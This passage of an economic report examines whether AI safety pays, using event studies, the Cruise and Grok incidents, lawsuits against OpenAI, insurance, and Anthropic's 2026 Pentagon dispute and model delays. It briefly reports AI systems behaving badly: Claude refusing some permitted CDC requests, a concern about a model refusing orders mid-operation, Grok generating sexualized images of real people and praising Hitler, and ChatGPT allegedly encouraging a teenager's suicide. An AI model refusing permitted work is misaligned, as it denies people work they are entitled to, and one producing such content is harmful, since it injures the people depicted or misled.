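Here the safeguard drives away two subscribers in every hundred but the label keeps three, so the company ends up with one more subscriber per hundred, though it must also pay for the safeguard. Detecting a difference of one percentage point would take about 38,000 people in each group, which is few for a company with hundreds of millions of users. The experiment should last a year because OpenAI's short test favoured the version of GPT-4o that it soon had to withdraw.

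The company could also vary the subscription price at random, as the supermarkets did with coffee, to measure how much the label is worth. It should then repeat the experiment with a safeguard that protects outsiders, such as blocking sexual images of real people. The coffee experiment suggests that some subscribers would pay for this safeguard, while the studies of refusals suggest that others would leave. The company would have to promise in advance to publish the results, whatever they showed, to make them credible.

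## Do accidents cost AI companies enough?

A safeguard that customers never notice can still pay for itself if it prevents an accident that would have cost the company more. Fines and compensation are easy to find in a company's accounts, but lost business is harder to see, so researchers often use share prices, which fall by roughly the amount investors expect the accident to reduce future profits.

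### Measuring the cost of an accident

An event study adds up a share's abnormal returns over the days around a piece of news. Abnormal returns are the movements that the wider market does not explain. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) uses about a year of trading, ending two days before the news, to estimate how the share normally moves with the market.

Suppose a company worth $20 billion makes a product that injures someone, and its shares usually move by 1.2% for every 1% move in the market:

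| Day | Market return | Predicted return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day of the news | −1.0% | −1.2% | −5.2% | −4.0% |
| One day later | +0.5% | +0.6% | −0.4% | −1.0% |
| Two days later | 0.0% | 0.0% | +1.0% | +1.0% |
| Total | | | | −4.0% |

The accident has cost shareholders 4% of $20 billion, or $800 million. If investors expect fines, compensation and repairs to total $200 million, the remaining $600 million is an estimate of the damage to the company's reputation. That damage includes lost customers and less favorable terms from lenders and suppliers.

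For a single accident, this estimate is very rough. If the share's abnormal return typically varies by 2 percentage points a day, it varies by about 3.5 points over three days. A fall of 4% could easily be chance, and a fall would have to reach about 6.8% to be statistically significant. Averaging 100 separate accidents reduces the typical error to about a third of a point, so large samples are much better evidence than famous scandals.

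### What older scandals and accidents cost

Shareholders lose money when a company's misconduct becomes public. Across 27 early event studies of irresponsible or illegal conduct, the news lowered abnormal returns by nearly one standard deviation. *Financial Crime and Punishment* (de Batz and Kočenda, 2023) pooled 480 estimates from 111 studies of financial crimes such as accounting fraud and insider dealing. The average loss was 4.8% over the days around the news, or 2.1% after correcting for journals' preference for large, negative results.

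Physical accidents usually cost less than that. According to the research that de Batz and Kočenda summarize, share prices fall less after product recalls and air disasters than after financial crimes, and hardly at all after environmental violations. The loss also depends on whether the company was at fault. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney found in 1989 that airlines lost about 2% of their value after crashes caused by their own pilots' errors, but no statistically significant amount after crashes that were not their fault.

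The evidence that data breaches lower a company's market value is weaker than it first appears. The median cyber incident at a company listed in the United States seems to reduce the company's market value by $123 million, but the average loss is no longer statistically significant after corrections for errors common in this research. Some breaches are still clearly expensive. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, lost about a third of its value in the week after it disclosed a huge breach in September 2017, and its shares took almost two years to recover.

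Most event studies cover only a few days, so they provide little evidence of how long losses last. After newspaper reports of bribery, pollution, discrimination and insider trading, abnormal losses kept growing for about a month. Over longer periods, too much else happens to a company to attribute its losses confidently to the original news.

The most important finding for AI is that the damage to a company's reputation depends on whom it harmed. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) studied companies penalized by British financial regulators, which announced each case only once, after settling the penalty. That makes it easy to separate the fine from the damage to reputation. The reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine when the company had wronged its customers or investors, but there was none when it had harmed anyone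 else. An earlier version of the paper (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2011) even found that share prices rose slightly after fines for harming other people, perhaps because investors had feared something worse.

### Share prices after AI incidents

Research on AI incidents is recent and uneven. The largest event study of AI failures, *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024), covers 120 cases in which a listed company's AI service went wrong. The companies lost value on average, and the losses were larger for small companies and in more recent years. Failures of accuracy had the largest effect, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. This order roughly fits Armour and colleagues' result, since inaccurate answers usually harm the customer, while unfair treatment often harms someone else.

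*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports much larger losses after AI incidents, with an average abnormal loss of 21%. But the average comes from only five American companies, so one or two very large losses could account for most of it. Other financial companies lost just 0.13%, which suggests that investors blamed the company involved rather than AI in general.

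*Do current regulations prevent unethical AI practices?* (Méndez-Suárez, Simón-Moya and Muñoz-de Prat, 2023) reached the opposite conclusion. It examined 31 large fines under European data-protection law, totaling €1.83 billion, which it treats as penalties for unethical AI. Only three were followed by a statistically significant loss, of between 9% and 13%. It argues that companies regard such fines as worth paying, and notes that Meta and its subsidiaries received several.

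Their data support a weaker conclusion. The average loss across the 31 cases was 2.1%, about the same as for other kinds of misconduct, but the estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Testing each company separately would miss most losses of that size. The list also dates Amazon's €746 million fine to February 2022, but Amazon had disclosed it in July 2021, so the 13% loss they measured cannot have been a reaction to the news. Many of the fines concern the handling of personal data in general and have no obvious link to AI.

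Investors may also react before anything goes wrong. *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) looked at American companies outside the technology industry when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Over the next two weeks, shares in companies with the lowest ratings for environmental, social and governance conduct did about four percentage points worse than shares in those with the highest. The gap was wider for companies with more exposure to AI, and ratings for privacy and data security mattered most.

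Analysts did not change their profit forecasts for the low-rated companies, but options that insure against a crash in those companies' shares became more expensive. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors began to demand a higher return for the risk of an AI disaster. If they are right, a business that uses AI carelessly pays more for capital, which is one way safety can pay. However, the main result comes from a single two-week period, and such ratings are a crude measure of how carefully a company uses AI.

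Individual falls in share price are hard to interpret, even when they are large. In February 2023 Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after an advertisement for Google's chatbot, Bard, contained a factual error. But Microsoft had launched a rival AI search engine the day before, and investors may have been more worried about that. In 2021 Tesla's shares fell about 5% when the American road-safety regulator began investigating 11 crashes involving its Autopilot system, but the analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Tesla Shares Crash as NHTSA Opens Autopilot Investigation* left his estimate of Tesla's value unchanged.

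### Cruise and Waymo

The clearest case of an AI accident destroying a business is Cruise, the driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors (GM). On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

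Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver, calling the vehicles unsafe and accusing the company of misrepresenting their safety. Regulators complained that Cruise had not properly told them about the dragging. The company then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) includes the recall in a short list of cases where an AI incident led a company to change its product, and attributes such changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press.

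By the end of 2023, Cruise's chief executive had resigned and the company had cut about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, after spending more than $10 billion on the company.

Cruise paid little in official fines: $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, $1.5 million to the federal road-safety regulator and $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report. Press reports put its settlement with the injured woman at between $8 million and $12 million. Together, these payments came to less than 0.2% of what GM had spent on Cruise. Losing permission to operate cost more, because Cruise still had to pay its engineers while a rival kept expanding.

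Some of GM's loss would have happened anyway. Cruise was already losing money heavily, and GM attributed its decision to growing competition and the cost of expanding. An event study can't separate these causes, because Cruise had no shares of its own and GM published its quarterly results on the day of the suspension. Regulators also suspended Cruise partly to punish it for how it had dealt with them, so a more candid company might have got its permits back sooner.

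Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, shows what Cruise lost. Waymo provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 400,000 by February 2026, when investors valued it at $126 billion. Waymo estimates that over 127 million miles without a human driver through September 2025, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same places. In a study of 25 million miles, researchers from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found that its cars had 92% fewer insurance claims for injury than human drivers.

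Waymo's employees did much of this research, but the insurance claims give some independent support. Even 127 million miles is too little driving to conclude much about deaths, because human drivers would have between one and two fatal crashes over that distance at the average American rate.

Waymo has also had accidents and recalls. It recalled the software in about 1,200 vehicles in May 2025 because of collisions with gates and chains, and in about 3,000 that December because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and the federal regulator opened an investigation. The company was still growing in early 2026. Regulators evidently don't close a driverless-taxi company after every accident, which matters because a company that expected to lose its licence whatever it did would gain little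 from being careful.

Cruise's penalty was so large because the victim was identifiable, one company had both built and operated the car that dragged her, and a regulator could stop the business within a day without having to prove damages in court. Similarly, after one of Uber's driverless test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the state suspended the company's testing, and Uber gave up the project two years later.

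### Grok

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has caused repeated scandals at far lower cost to its maker. In May 2025 it brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions. In July Grok praised Adolf Hitler on the social network X. A Turkish court blocked some of its content, and xAI apologized.

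Less than a week after the Hitler posts, the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar contracts for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In September the government's purchasing agency agreed to offer Grok to federal departments for 42 cents each. Officials had probably negotiated much of the defence contract before the scandal, so they may not have been indifferent to the posts, but the scandal was not serious enough to make them cancel.

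A worse episode began in late December 2025, when people used Grok to undress women and children in photographs posted on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot in January. The European Commission and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened investigations.

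The scandal did not seem to deter investors. On 6 January 2026, in the middle of it, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, though most of the investors had presumably committed their money before the images spread. A week later the American defence secretary said Grok would run on the Pentagon's networks. In February Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in a deal that valued it at $250 billion, slightly more than its reported valuation in January. That deal gives no sign that the scandal had reduced xAI's value, but Musk controlled both companies, so the price was not a normal market price.

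The effect on usage is harder to judge. In January xAI reported about 600 million monthly users across X and Grok, a figure that doesn't separate people who chose to use Grok from people who only use X.

Grok's victims were at least as visible as Cruise's, and it was just as clear who had made the product. But xAI didn't need a licence to run a chatbot, most of the victims weren't its customers, and some users wanted the feature that did the harm. The national bans were the closest equivalent to the suspension of Cruise's permits, and they seem to have had some effect. Within days of the first bans, xAI said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia then restored access within about a month.

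Fines could still make accidents more expensive. Allmendinger and colleagues note that Ofcom can fine an online service up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, and the European Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6%. On revenue of $3 billion, for example, the maximum fines would be $300 million and $180 million. Together, these would equal 2.4% of the $20 billion that xAI raised in January. The fines could be much higher if regulators counted the revenue of a larger parent company.

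### What lawsuits could cost OpenAI

People harmed by a chatbot can also sue. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that he had misused the product. Seven more suits followed in November, some over suicides and others over delusions. Florida and eight other states, which sued in 2026, have more resources than private plaintiffs and can ask courts for penalties on behalf of the public.

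The sums individual families might win are small next to OpenAI's annualized revenue, which passed $20 billion in 2025. If 20 families each won $10 million, the total of $200 million would be 1% of that revenue, or less than four days' worth. OpenAI has grown since, so the share would now be smaller. Juries can add punitive damages, and a defeat would lead to more suits, but it would take hundreds of $10 million verdicts to threaten the company.

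The states could cost it far more, depending on how a court counts violations. California's consumer-protection law, for example, allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The maximum would be $2.5 million for 1,000 violations, but $2.5 billion if a court counted each of a million users as a violation. States can also ask a judge to order changes to the product. Like the loss of a permit, such an order could cost a company much more than the damages, especially if the order limited how teenagers use its chatbot.

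It is hard to prove that a chatbot caused a death. A suicide usually has several causes, and OpenAI can point to warnings, other influences and its terms of use.

Yet a court can make harm to outsiders very expensive if the law makes damages easy to calculate. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about a third of its revenue that year, to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That was about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 works. The authors weren't customers, but each work had a known owner, and copyright law sets damages per work, so they didn't have to prove how much money each author had lost.

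### Insurance

Insurance could turn these uncertain future costs into a bill that companies pay every year. Suppose a business buys $10 million of cover for errors by its AI system, and the insurer expects a 2% chance of a full claim in a given year. The expected loss is $200,000, and the premium will be somewhat higher. If a safeguard halves the risk and the insurer passes on the saving, the premium falls by about $100,000 a year. A safeguard costing $60,000 a year would pay for itself, even if no accident happened and no customer noticed the safeguard.

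Insurers already do something like this for cyberattacks, and a few have begun to do it for AI. Many cyber insurers refuse to cover a business that lets staff log in with only a password. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. Waymo's claims record is the kind of evidence an insurer needs to offer a discount, because it covers millions of miles and many similar small accidents. Chatbot developers have no comparable record for rare but serious harms.

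Many insurers have responded to this uncertainty by excluding AI from their coverage. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for almost any use of AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to use such exclusions.

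An insurance exclusion has mixed effects on safety. A business that can pay for its own accidents has more reason to be careful when no insurer will share the cost, and it may ask its AI supplier to accept more of the liability. A business that couldn't pay the damages anyway has no such reason, and without an insurer, nobody checks its precautions.

Frontier developers have bought some insurance, but not nearly enough for a disaster. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Nolan reported that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The warning is plausible, because the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had roughly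 $700 billion of capital in 2025 and need it for hurricanes and earthquakes too. A harm of $5 trillion would be about seven times that capital.

No insurer can offer a meaningful discount for preventing a loss it will not cover. A government could cover the largest losses and charge developers according to their risk, but it would have the same difficulty judging how safe each developer is.

### Which harms reach the accounts

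Companies' warnings to investors give a broader picture of the harms they expect to pay for. Listed companies in the United States must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings of the companies involved and checked whether each company warned of that type of risk before the incident or in its next regular filing.

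| Type of harm | Incidents with no matching warning |
|---|---|
| System failures, such as errors and security flaws | 33% |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 42% |
| Privacy, discrimination, toxic content, unsafe use and employment | 55–64% |
| Harm to public information, democracy or the distribution of power | 98% |

The tendency of large companies to disclose more types of risk can't explain the pattern. When Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents, they found that chance alone would have produced an earlier warning for 29% of the harms to society, compared with the actual 1%. Companies have also become much better at disclosing system failures. The share of these without an earlier warning fell from 61% in 2016–2019 to 19% in 2024–2026, while the share for harms to society has hardly changed.

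When criminals commit fraud with fake advertisements made by AI, the victims lose money directly, but American law largely shields the platform that carries the advertisements. The platform therefore has less to lose than its users do. There was no matching warning for 42% of these incidents.

A harm may have cost a company money even if the company did not warn of it. Companies may fail to disclose real risks, and a harm that would ruin a small business can be too minor for Alphabet to mention. The data also leave out companies that were private, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Still, the pattern agrees with the share-price evidence that companies pay most reliably for failures that hurt their customers or themselves.

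Chakravorti and Oxfam keep a register of 103 AI risks, in which they try to record who bore the costs. One entry concerns doctors whose skills declined as they came to rely on an algorithm. Chakravorti says Anthropic's prospectus does not mention this kind of deskilling. A hospital may not notice the decline for years, and by then it would struggle to blame any particular supplier.

Armour and colleagues' results suggest that a regulator would have to fine a company about ten times as much for harming outsiders as for harming customers to give it the same reason to be careful. A company fined $10 million for harming its customers also loses nearly $90 million through damage to its reputation, for a total of almost $100 million, while a company fined the same amount for harming outsiders loses only the $10 million. Writing for VoxEU, Armour and colleagues argued that penalties should be much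 greater when the victims are outsiders.

Fines under current law can be large enough to match moderate harms, but the limit is far too low for a catastrophe. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide revenue for prohibited practices, which would be $1.4 billion for a company with revenue of $20 billion. If a catastrophe caused $5 trillion of harm, that fine would equal less than 0.03% of it.

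## What has it cost to refuse customers and hold models back?

Restraint can cost an AI company money, just as carelessness can through fines and lawsuits. In 2026 Anthropic refused an important customer and held back models, and court filings and its prospectus give some idea of the cost.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic allowed the Pentagon some uses that it forbids ordinary customers, such as offensive cyber operations. But its terms always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon accepted those terms for some time, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

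The two prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, one on weapons that operate without human control and one on surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run such weapons, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

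On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could do no business with the company, even outside their military work.

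The Pentagon formally applied the label on 3 March and three days later ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days. The label is meant to keep out suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage or spy on military systems, and the government normally reserves it for companies from unfriendly countries.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it and had denied the company a chance to respond first. In Washington, a federal appeals court refused in April to suspend the label under the other law, and upheld it two to one on 25 September. Lin's ruling stayed in effect, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation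 of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that it would probably grant the request, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### The arguments on each side

The government argues that an army cannot depend on a supplier that keeps a say over lawful operations. Thayer (2026) made this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty an essential supplier creates by reserving control over how the military uses its product. *Anthropic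 Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the appeals court's majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, reasoning that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in operations.

In 2025 Claude had already refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Still, a commander could reasonably worry that a model might refuse an order halfway through an operation.

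Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular military operation and had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin thought the threat to use the Defense Production Act undermined that argument, since it implied that the military could not do without Claude. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, wrote that the law does not treat a contractor's open and honest enforcement of its restrictions as a supply-chain risk.

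Even Lin said the Pentagon was free to buy its AI elsewhere, and losing a customer's business is the ordinary cost of refusing that customer. But this customer could also order other agencies to stop using Anthropic and frighten private companies into leaving. A bank or a hospital could do neither, so the dispute is a poor guide to the cost of refusing a private customer.

### What the refusal cost

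The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales* lists the damage estimates that three Anthropic executives gave the court in March.

| Loss reported or feared | Amount |
|---|---|
| Yearly revenue from existing and expected Pentagon contracts | More than $150 million |
| Yearly revenue expected from the whole public sector, if defence contractors also left | More than $500 million |
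| Future sales lost when a partner moved a Food and Drug Administration project to a rival | More than $100 million |
| Disrupted negotiations with financial institutions | About $180 million |
| A contract put on hold | $15 million |
| A financial technology company's cut to its contract | $5 million |
| Effect on the whole business in 2026 | "Multiple billions" |

These amounts overlap, so adding them up would count some losses twice. The disrupted negotiations may also have succeeded later.

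The largest figure depends on a guess about how customers would interpret the government's orders. The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* reproduces the explanation by Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer. If customers thought the orders covered only work for the Pentagon, hundreds of millions of dollars were at risk. If they took a broader view and feared that they could lose government contracts by dealing with Anthropic at all, the company might lose 50–100% of its revenue from businesses that depend on the Pentagon. Rao's team weighted these possibilities by how likely each kind of customer was to take the broader view. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose such businesses were worth $4 billion a year to Anthropic and half of them, measured by revenue, took the broader view. If those customers cut their spending by 75%, Anthropic would lose $1.5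 billion a year.

Anthropic had a reason to make the damage look large in court, because a court will usually suspend a government order only to prevent serious harm. When it talked to customers, it had a reason to make the damage look small. Semafor reported in March that the company insisted the label would have little impact on its business, and Anthropic said the label applied only to work done directly under Pentagon contracts. The two messages are compatible if customers accepted that narrow interpretation.

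Fortune reported that Microsoft's lawyers had concluded the company could keep working with Anthropic outside defence. Lockheed Martin expected little disruption because it did not depend on any single AI supplier. That is less reassuring for Anthropic, since a customer that would hardly notice losing Claude can easily stop paying for it.

The Pentagon terminated its contracts with Anthropic, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. By mid-June, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI work to other models, Fortune reported.

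Anthropic's annualized revenue, meaning a recent month's sales multiplied by 12, still rose from $14 billion in February to $47 billion in May, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Rao had also warned that frightened investors might make it harder to raise money, but in late May Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, up from $380 billion at the time of the dispute.

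Anthropic might have grown even faster without the refusal, so its fast growth doesn't show that the refusal cost nothing. But the losses were small relative to its revenue. The Pentagon contracts were worth about 0.5% of the $33.3 billion that Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026, and the entire public-sector forecast about 1.5%. Anthropic was also short of computing power for part of the year, so it may have sold other customers some of the capacity that the Pentagon would have used. The April ruling in Washington weighed national security against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, and the evidence since then supports that description.

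A smaller company might not have survived the same treatment. Losing $150 million in sales would halve the business of a start-up that sells $300 million a year. The 2026 dispute therefore shows that a refusal can be affordable for a company with many other customers, but it is weak evidence about a firm that depends on a single customer.

### What the refusal earned

The clearest gain came from consumers. On 28 February, the day after Trump's order, Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most popular free app in Apple's American App Store, according to LightSource. Given the timing, the dispute very likely caused at least part of the rise, either because people admired the refusal or because they had seen Claude in the news.

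Free downloads bring in no money by themselves. At $20 a month, Anthropic would need 625,000 new subscribers to stay for a year to bring in $150 million, and it would have to pay for the computing they used. Nobody outside the company knows how many of the people who downloaded Claude that week subscribed.

There is much less evidence of a gain among businesses. More than 100 of them contacted Anthropic after the orders to express fear and confusion about being associated with it. Revenue surged that spring mainly because of demand for coding, not because of the refusal.

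OpenAI quickly made its own deal with the Pentagon and claimed that its protections went further than Anthropic's, according to a headline in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud*. Hegseth had told Amodei in February that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. If OpenAI's claim is right, Anthropic could perhaps have protected the public and lost less business. If it is wrong, the Pentagon can now get from another company what Anthropic refused to sell. Either way, the people the two restrictions were meant to protect don't pay Anthropic for that protection.

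Anthropic keeps some bargaining power because the government still wants its best models. While the Pentagon was defending the label in court, officials were discussing how to work with the company on Mythos, its model for finding security flaws. A supplier with a less capable product would have had little to offer after a dispute like this.

### Political backlash as a business risk

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its views on safety could lead to investigations, selective enforcement of the rules, worse treatment in government contracts and visa difficulties for its staff. In the filing, Anthropic doesn't name Trump, but says it has spoken out on AI policy and backed political groups, and expects to keep doing both.

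The dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" whoever wins in court, according to the prospectus passage Nolan quotes. Customers might postpone purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. Several of these things had already happened to Anthropic when it filed.

Other government actions are harder to connect to the refusal. In June Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against an export control, and its prospectus lists the return of such controls as a risk. Officials may have wanted them for security reasons unrelated to the February dispute.

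Most research on corporate responsibility finds that politics pushes companies to behave better, partly because they hope to avoid regulation. In this case, a government penalized a company for a restriction the company considered responsible. The commercial payoff of safety therefore depends partly on who is in power, and a company that makes safety central to its public image is more exposed to a change of government than one that does the same work quietly.

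### What a delay puts at risk

Unlike refusing a customer, holding back a model affects every customer at once. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its precautions "could slow our capability gains". It also disclosed that models released within the previous six months brought in more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue. AI models go out of date quickly, so a company that stops releasing new ones will soon be selling something that few customers want.

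The 80% figure allows a rough estimate of what a six-week delay puts at risk:

sales at risk = quarterly revenue × share from recent models × (days of delay / days in the quarter)

For the third quarter that is $16.96 billion × 0.8 × (42 / 92), or about $6.2 billion. Only the first row of the table uses that figure unchanged. The other two rows depend on invented assumptions about how customers would behave.

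| Assumption (rough estimates) | Sales lost in six weeks |
|---|---|
| Every sale of a recent model disappears | $6.2 billion |
| A quarter of those sales go to rivals | $1.5 billion |
| One sale in twenty goes to a rival | $0.3 billion |

The first row is an upper bound on the sales lost during the delay itself, at the third quarter's level of business, because Anthropic goes on selling its current models when it postpones the next one. The 80% shows how quickly customers move to a new model once it is available, but most of them would presumably have bought the older one if Anthropic had offered nothing newer. Some customers will wait, and others would need weeks of engineering work to switch to a rival, by which time the delay would be over. The lost profit would also be smaller than the lost sales, because Anthropic saves some computing on every request a customer doesn't make.

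The estimate leaves out customers who never return. If a delay permanently cost Anthropic 5% of its business, the company would lose about $3.4 billion a year at the third quarter's rate, and after two years the total would exceed $6.2 billion. The chance that a rival takes the lead during a delay is therefore a greater danger than the sales lost during the delay.

### Earlier limited releases

Limited releases have had very different commercial results. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse. It was not selling the model, so it lost no sales.

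Anthropic's first delay may have been its most expensive. By its own account, it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Claude reached the public the following March. Far more people now use ChatGPT as their main assistant than use Claude. An earlier launch might not have changed that, since Anthropic was tiny and had little computing power, but being first clearly helped OpenAI.

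Anthropic's Mythos model is the best example of a limited release that seems to have made money. In April 2026 Anthropic said the model was too powerful for general release and offered it only to selected organizations, to find and fix flaws in their software. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, called this an unusual stance for a company preparing to go public, but one that could pay off. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers.

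The Next Web reported that Mythos found more than 10,000 previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems, and credited the model with part of Anthropic's growth that spring. Restricting the model drew attention to its power and put Anthropic in contact with security teams at large organizations, which also buy other products. A narrow release needs less computing than a general one.

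The restriction still cost sales, since customers outside the programme wanted Mythos and couldn't buy it. Without separate sales figures for the model, outsiders can't tell whether the publicity was worth more than the lost sales. Customers were excited about the model's ability to find flaws, so a company that held back a mediocre model for safety reasons would get no such publicity.

The advantage is also temporary. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without similar safeguards. Once a rival sells a comparable model to anyone, withholding one protects fewer people and loses more customers.

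### The six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Amodei said Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. He said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

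The decision also took staff time. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring in recent months when Amodei announced the delay and the transfer of more than 100 others. The company will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to help develop the next. Customers can use the model during that time, so the wait doesn't directly reduce sales, but it may slow the company's research.

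The delay came at a difficult moment for Anthropic's reputation. More than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI developer. If the delay has any commercial benefit, some of it may come from repairing relations with the people who had most admired the company and whom it most wants to hire.

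Investors did not seem to mind. The shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan, and were up about 8% in early trading, at $98.85, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). They closed up 15.9%.

All three figures include the effect of the wider market's movement that day, and the shares hadn't traded long enough for an event study to remove it. Still, the market is unlikely to account for the whole increase. If Anthropic's shares typically rose 2% for every 1% rise in the market, the market would have had to gain about 8% that day, and it rarely gains that much in a day.

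A rise specific to Anthropic could still have had other causes. Rumours had spread over the weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The shares were also volatile. They had fallen below their $83 issue price the week before. The 8% rise to $98.85 implies that they had recovered to about $91.50 by the last close before the announcement, a gain of at least 10% within a few days without any news of a delay.

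The share price is also too volatile to measure the cost. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.4 trillion soon after its listing. Even if the delay had cost it the full $6.2 billion, that would be about 0.4% of its value, too little to detect in a share price that can move 10% in a day. We can conclude at most that investors did not regard the announcement as a disaster.

### How much time the delay buys

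The pause in pretraining may have cost little partly because it has little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose worked example Gan used, that the pause will postpone their arrival by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

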